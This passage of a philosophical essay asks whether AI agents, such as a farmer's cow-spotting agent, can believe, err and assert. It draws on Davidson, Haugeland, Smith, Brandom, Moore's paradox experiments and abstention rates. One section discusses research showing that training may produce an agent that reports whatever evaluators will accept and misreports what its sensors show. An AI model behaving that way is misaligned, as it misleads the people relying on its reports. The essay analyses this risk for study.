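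It is also unclear which thing would have the belief. Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives probabilities for the next one. The function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about each case in five separate attempts, then asked for several probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which attempt they followed. Two running copies of one model can therefore reach different conclusions about the same evidence. If the farmer's agent has a belief about the hedge, it belongs to the running agent, because the underlying function stays the same when the agent learns that the cow was a bush.

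### Davidson on the possibility of error

Davidson's theory is harder for machines to satisfy than the passage Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote suggests. In that passage, he says that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. But he also argued, in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken. A believer therefore needs the concept of belief, including the contrast between true and false beliefs.

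He later used surprise to explain the idea. If you think there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you realise that what you believed was false, which is more than just ceasing to expect a coin. In the same way, the walker who finds leaves by the hedge can say, "I thought it was a cow." The mower only changed its label from "cow" to "bush", and nothing in it represented the old label as wrong.

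A language agent can easily write "Yesterday I recorded a cow, but it was a bush." To satisfy Davidson, it would also have to act on this correction. For example, it might look again at other entries it made from the same camera at dusk, because whatever caused one mistake could have caused more. It should also be able to apply the idea of a false belief to others, perhaps by warning the farmer that a visitor will probably take the bush for a cow. An agent that did these things reliably, in situations unlike those in its training, would have much of what Davidson thought surprise showed.

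Davidson's requirement is probably too strict as a condition on all belief. A two-year-old who points at the bush and says "Cow!" seems to have a false belief, whether or not she can think about beliefs. Davidson was willing to deny beliefs to animals without language, but that would exclude bees, which Byrne thinks have knowledge. However, the requirement does describe something the walker can do and the deer that bolted from the bush probably cannot, which is to treat one of his own earlier states as a mistake rather than just move on to a new one.

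### Haugeland and Smith on commitment to the world

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that recognising mistakes takes two kinds of skill. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates them with someone who takes a distant cow for a deer. *Mundane skills* let the person recognise deer and cows. These skills alone cannot reveal the mistake, because finding a deer from far away and a cow from nearby is a contradiction only if deer do not turn into cows. *Constitutive skills* let the person tell whether findings fit standards like this one.

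Haugeland added that the person must be committed to the standard. One such standard is the rule that deer do not turn into cows. If people gave up this rule whenever two findings together conflicted with it, no finding would ever count against another. This account improves on Holt's attempt to explain error as contradiction, because the perceiver only has to be able to discover a conflict, even if they never do.

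Engineers could give the farmer's agent a rule that a thing by a hedge does not change from a cow into a bush overnight. When two entries broke the rule, the agent could send the mower back for another look. Haugeland would want more than this. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he uses science as an example. He says that scientists must "give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation, and must be ready to abandon a whole theory if repeated efforts to resolve the conflicts fail. He holds that original intentionality presupposes this willingness to take responsibility.

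Crowell, in *Commitment*, quotes Haugeland as describing the commitment as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance" rather than an obligation or a status that a community confers. The best observable evidence of such a stance would be that the agent persists even when this leaves it worse off. It might, for example, use up the mower's battery on a second look at the hedge that nobody had asked for. But a programmer could have written a rule that produced this behaviour. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, connects Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn with their lack of a sense of self that events could enlarge or diminish. If caring requires such a self, a machine without one doesn't care, however often it checks.

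Haugeland was confident in 2006 that computing machines could not take responsibility because, he argued, a machine cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. But this compares the instructions a person receives with the code a machine runs. A farmhand can disobey the farmer but cannot disobey the physiology of his neurons. The equivalent for a language agent is declining an instruction, which today's agents sometimes do. Their training may explain why they decline, just as the farmhand's upbringing may explain why he disobeys.

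*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland leaves no room for the standards to be false. If everything we call a cat turned out to be a robot, he would have to say there had never been any cats, though it seems more natural to say we had been wrong about cats. The objection matters for machines because checking for conflicts under a fixed rule will not reveal that the rule is false. If the agent's rule is that bushes never move, and the farmer transplants one, the agent should be able to question the rule as well as its two sightings.

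Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, took up Haugeland's concern with commitment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". This is much narrower than judgement as settling that something is so. The walker at the gate formed a false belief about the bush within a second, without any dispassionate or deliberative thought. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls Smith's conception highly idealised, which it is if we use it to decide who can make an ordinary mistake.

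Part of Smith's account applies more directly to perception. He thinks a system capable of judgement must *defer* to the world, which means knowing that it has to revise a representation that disagrees with the world. The blog post *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes his example of a computer that copies a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and it cannot represent the difference between a particular stick and whatever is in the slot.

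The same trick might fool a person, so being fooled cannot be what matters. If the farmer asks a helper to watch the cow by the gate, and a neighbour secretly swaps it for a similar one, the helper will keep watching the wrong cow. Once someone explains the swap, however, the helper will realise which notes are about the wrong animal and can look for the right one. An agent could do the same if it kept a separate history for each cow, but not if it stored only "the cow by the gate". Correcting the mistake in this way would be observable evidence of at least part of what Smith has in mind.

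*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's ideas to ChatGPT and argues that it cannot judge what is true because it has no connection to the world to test its words against. The farmer's agent has a camera and a mower, so this objection applies less easily to it. But a connection is not enough for Smith, since the computer was also connected to the USB stick. Smith's book also claims that driving safely in a city requires judgement. A review in the *London Review of Books* replies that careful engineering might make a car safe enough even if the car did not know what it was doing. That may well be right about safety, but it leaves open whether the car believes anything about the road.

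Some critics think the way language models work already settles whether they make judgements. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a human judgement is a commitment directed at the world, whereas a model's is merely a prediction about words. A model can defend its judgement only by generating further plausible text, but a person, too, can only produce more words or actions. We could describe these as muscle contractions without showing that no judgement caused them. Similarly, a process that predicts words might use a state that works like a belief, and experiments such as Smolin and Wilder's are a way to test whether it does.

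### Brandom on parrots and speakers

Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as a person, but it would not know that red things are coloured or that a red thing is not green all over. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks neither the parrot nor a thermostat understands its responses, although the responses can mean something to us. He develops Wilfrid Sellars's idea that a response has conceptual content if it plays a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. On this view, a speaker grasps a concept by mastering the inferences that go with it.

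On this account, the classifier that labelled the bush "cow" was like the parrot. To use the concept of a cow, a system would have to treat "It's a cow" as a reason to say "It's an animal" and as incompatible with "It's rooted in the ground". It would also have to give a reason for the claim when asked. Language models do all of this much better than parrots, so Brandom's example is less of an objection to them than people sometimes assume.

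They don't do it perfectly, however. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes to measure how well models stand by what follows from their answers. A speaker who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is committed to its being a city in France, and cannot coherently deny it. The measure could be useful on the farm. If the agent texts that there is a cow by the hedge and then recommends pruning the cow, it has failed to stand by what its text implied, that the thing it saw is an animal and not a plant.

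Brandom also says that speakers take on commitments, which goes beyond drawing the right inferences. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that even a rich internal model of the world has only the significance people give it by interpreting it and taking it up. On this view, the agent's inferences become commitments only when people hold somebody to them. Yet people also acquire commitments through how others treat them. A child learns what it means to promise partly because adults complain when she breaks a promise. If the farmer complained about the false text, and the agent withdrew it and corrected the feeding plan that relied on it, the agent would differ less from a speaker than *Asymmetric Communication* suggests. It is still disputed whether the agent is accountable or only behaves as if it were.

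### Asserting, relaying and pretending

Liars assert things they do not believe, so the text to the farmer raises a separate question from the entry in the agent's memory. Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion by whether they define it through its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. The text has a normal effect of an assertion, since the farmer puts on a coat and goes out. It has the normal cause only if the agent believes there is a cow. On a theory based on norms, the text is an assertion only if the agent is subject to a rule such as "assert only what you know". On John MacFarlane's commitment theory, it is an assertion only if the agent is committed to withdrawing it if someone shows that it is untrue.

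Cappelen and Dever do not choose among these theories. One of them doubts that assertion is a useful category, and the other has some sympathy with Peter Hanks's view that predicating a property of a thing already commits us to its having that property. Hanks's view resembles the critical realists' account of perceiving, because it implies that we can't represent the thing by the hedge as a cow without committing ourselves to its being one. Scott Soames disagrees, saying that we can imagine an object as red without committing ourselves to its being red.

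Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), think the claim that chatbots can make assertions, and sometimes already do, deserves to be taken seriously, but they find the objections weighty. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first condition, though further training for accuracy could give its outputs a descriptive function.

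The second condition is harder to assess. A farmer can give the agent a bad rating, and a developer may later use the rating to change the model's weights. But the farmer can also recalibrate a thermometer that reads too high, and that isn't a sanction. For the rating to count as one, the agent would at least have to respond to it as a complaint, for example by checking what else it had recently told the farmer.

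Perhaps the agent only relays what someone else asserts. When a mower displays "Battery low", its manufacturer has already decided what the message means and when it appears. This account works less well for "A cow is still out", because nobody at the company has an opinion about this hedge. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating chatbots as proxies does not settle who is responsible for what they produce. He thinks the best candidate is the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that it speaks or broaden our idea of responsibility. However, a company can be liable for a false message without having asserted it, just as it can be liable for a faulty brake.

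On a third view, the agent *simulates* a speaker and the farmer plays along. Mallory (2023) treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe that can still give people knowledge, much as scientific instruments and models do. The farmer can pretend that someone sent the text and still rely on it, provided such texts are usually right. If the text is false, nobody has made a false assertion, but the farmer has received a bad reading. This view suits a farmer who treats the agent as an elaborate cow detector. It is less satisfying when the farmer asks why the agent thought it saw a cow, because the answer is supposed to give the agent's reasons.

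A remark that G. E. Moore discussed in 1942 helps to separate asserting from relaying. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet it sounds absurd when someone asserts it. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first half represent themselves as believing it. The remark isn't absurd if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. Similarly, "There is a cow by the hedge, but I have no beliefs about it" would make sense from an instrument that merely passed on a reading. If it sounds absurd from the agent, that is a sign that we are treating the agent as asserting something.

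Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity of saying such things as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They asked the models whether it would make sense for Robin to say this in two situations. In one, she was sincerely making a statement. In the other, a teacher had asked her to read out a worksheet and add a comment of her own. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading than when she was making a statement. For an ordinary, coherent sentence, the reading task made a difference of only 6 points. This suggests that the models took into account what Robin was doing with the words as well as the words themselves.

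The researchers then looked for the source of these answers by asking the models what Robin would say in various states of mind and, separately, what state of mind she was in when she said the odd sentence. In one case, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it is. Most of the models' answers implied that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said it, the models treated this same state of mind as a possible explanation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning.

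Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The mismatch supports this conclusion, though people who know a rule also apply it inconsistently. Even perfect answers about Robin would not show that the models assert anything themselves, since a person can judge chess games well without playing.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) develops Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort finished games into wins and losses, but did not know that players try to win, would not understand winning. Similarly, understanding truth requires knowing that speakers aim to assert what is true, and a competent speaker who judges a sentence to be false normally has a motive not to assert it. By this standard, a model should both classify sentences correctly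 and avoid outputting the ones it classifies as false.

Training might instead give a model the aim of outputting what its evaluators will accept. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of a weather-reporting agent. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against measurements, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The agent might learn to report its best estimate, or to give the answer its evaluators would rate as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method using only feedback on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct.

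If the farmer's agent learned the second policy, it would text "cow" whenever the farmer would think there was a cow. At dusk, it might do this even when its other sensors showed that the thing was a bush. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that training will avoid this result, and does not imply that most training leads to it. Similarly, a pupil who has given only correct answers may have learned the subject or may have learned what the teacher wants. We can usually tell which by seeing what the pupil does when the teacher is wrong.

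### Withholding an answer

The Stoics thought that a perceiver could decline to assent to an impression. A system that always produces an answer gives no sign of being able to do this, so an obvious test is whether it ever abstains. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

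The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and withheld answers together. It can vary a great deal between two models that know exactly the same things. Imagine a model that faces 100 questions and has well-calibrated confidence. It gives its best answer a 90 per cent chance of being right on 50 of the questions, a 50 per cent chance on 30 and a 10 per cent chance on 20. The results then depend on how confident it has to be before it answers:

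| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The most cautious version has the lowest guessing rate, but it withholds 17 answers that would have been right. A model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero. The gap between 59 and 4 per cent therefore need not mean that Argon has a capacity for judgement that Astra lacks. The two models may have different thresholds for answering because their training rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones differently.

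Abstention is also better evidence about assertion than about assent. A witness may refuse to answer even when she is sure what happened. A quiz contestant may say "Lima" because there is no penalty for a wrong answer, without believing it. So Astra's guesses do not show that it took its wrong answers to be true, and Argon's abstentions do not show that it had no settled answer. To learn more, we would have to look at their decisions as well as their words. If the farmer's agent texts "I can't tell what is by the hedge" but plans every task as though a cow were there, it has withheld only the assertion.

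A learned threshold does not seem to rule out judgement, because people also seem to have thresholds and to learn many of them. A walker who was once chased by a bull will probably need less evidence to take a dark shape for a cow or bull than one who has only met calves. Neither walker chose this level of caution or could state it as a percentage. Someone may object that a smoke alarm has a threshold too, and that a system with a learned threshold is not judging either, however well it sets the threshold. But if a learned threshold ruled out judgement, the walker at the gate did not judge that there was a cow, although he certainly came to believe it.

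A defender of the distinction can say that a person can reconsider the threshold. The walker may decide he has become too nervous about cattle and wait for a better look next time. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that strong models can also adjust their thresholds, since the best came close to following those the researchers set, which ranged from 5 to 33 per cent. Following an instruction to be more careful is easier than working out that one should be, but people often become more careful only because someone tells them to.

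The main difference between the smoke alarm and the walker is that the alarm makes a noise when it reaches its threshold, whereas the walker draws conclusions, changes his route and can later take back what he thought. The farmer could check whether the agent is more like the walker by telling it that the camera lens has been muddy since Monday. An agent with only a fixed threshold would go on answering as before, but one whose answers depended on reasons would become less sure about the shape by the hedge, recheck the week's other entries and ask the farmer to wipe the lens.
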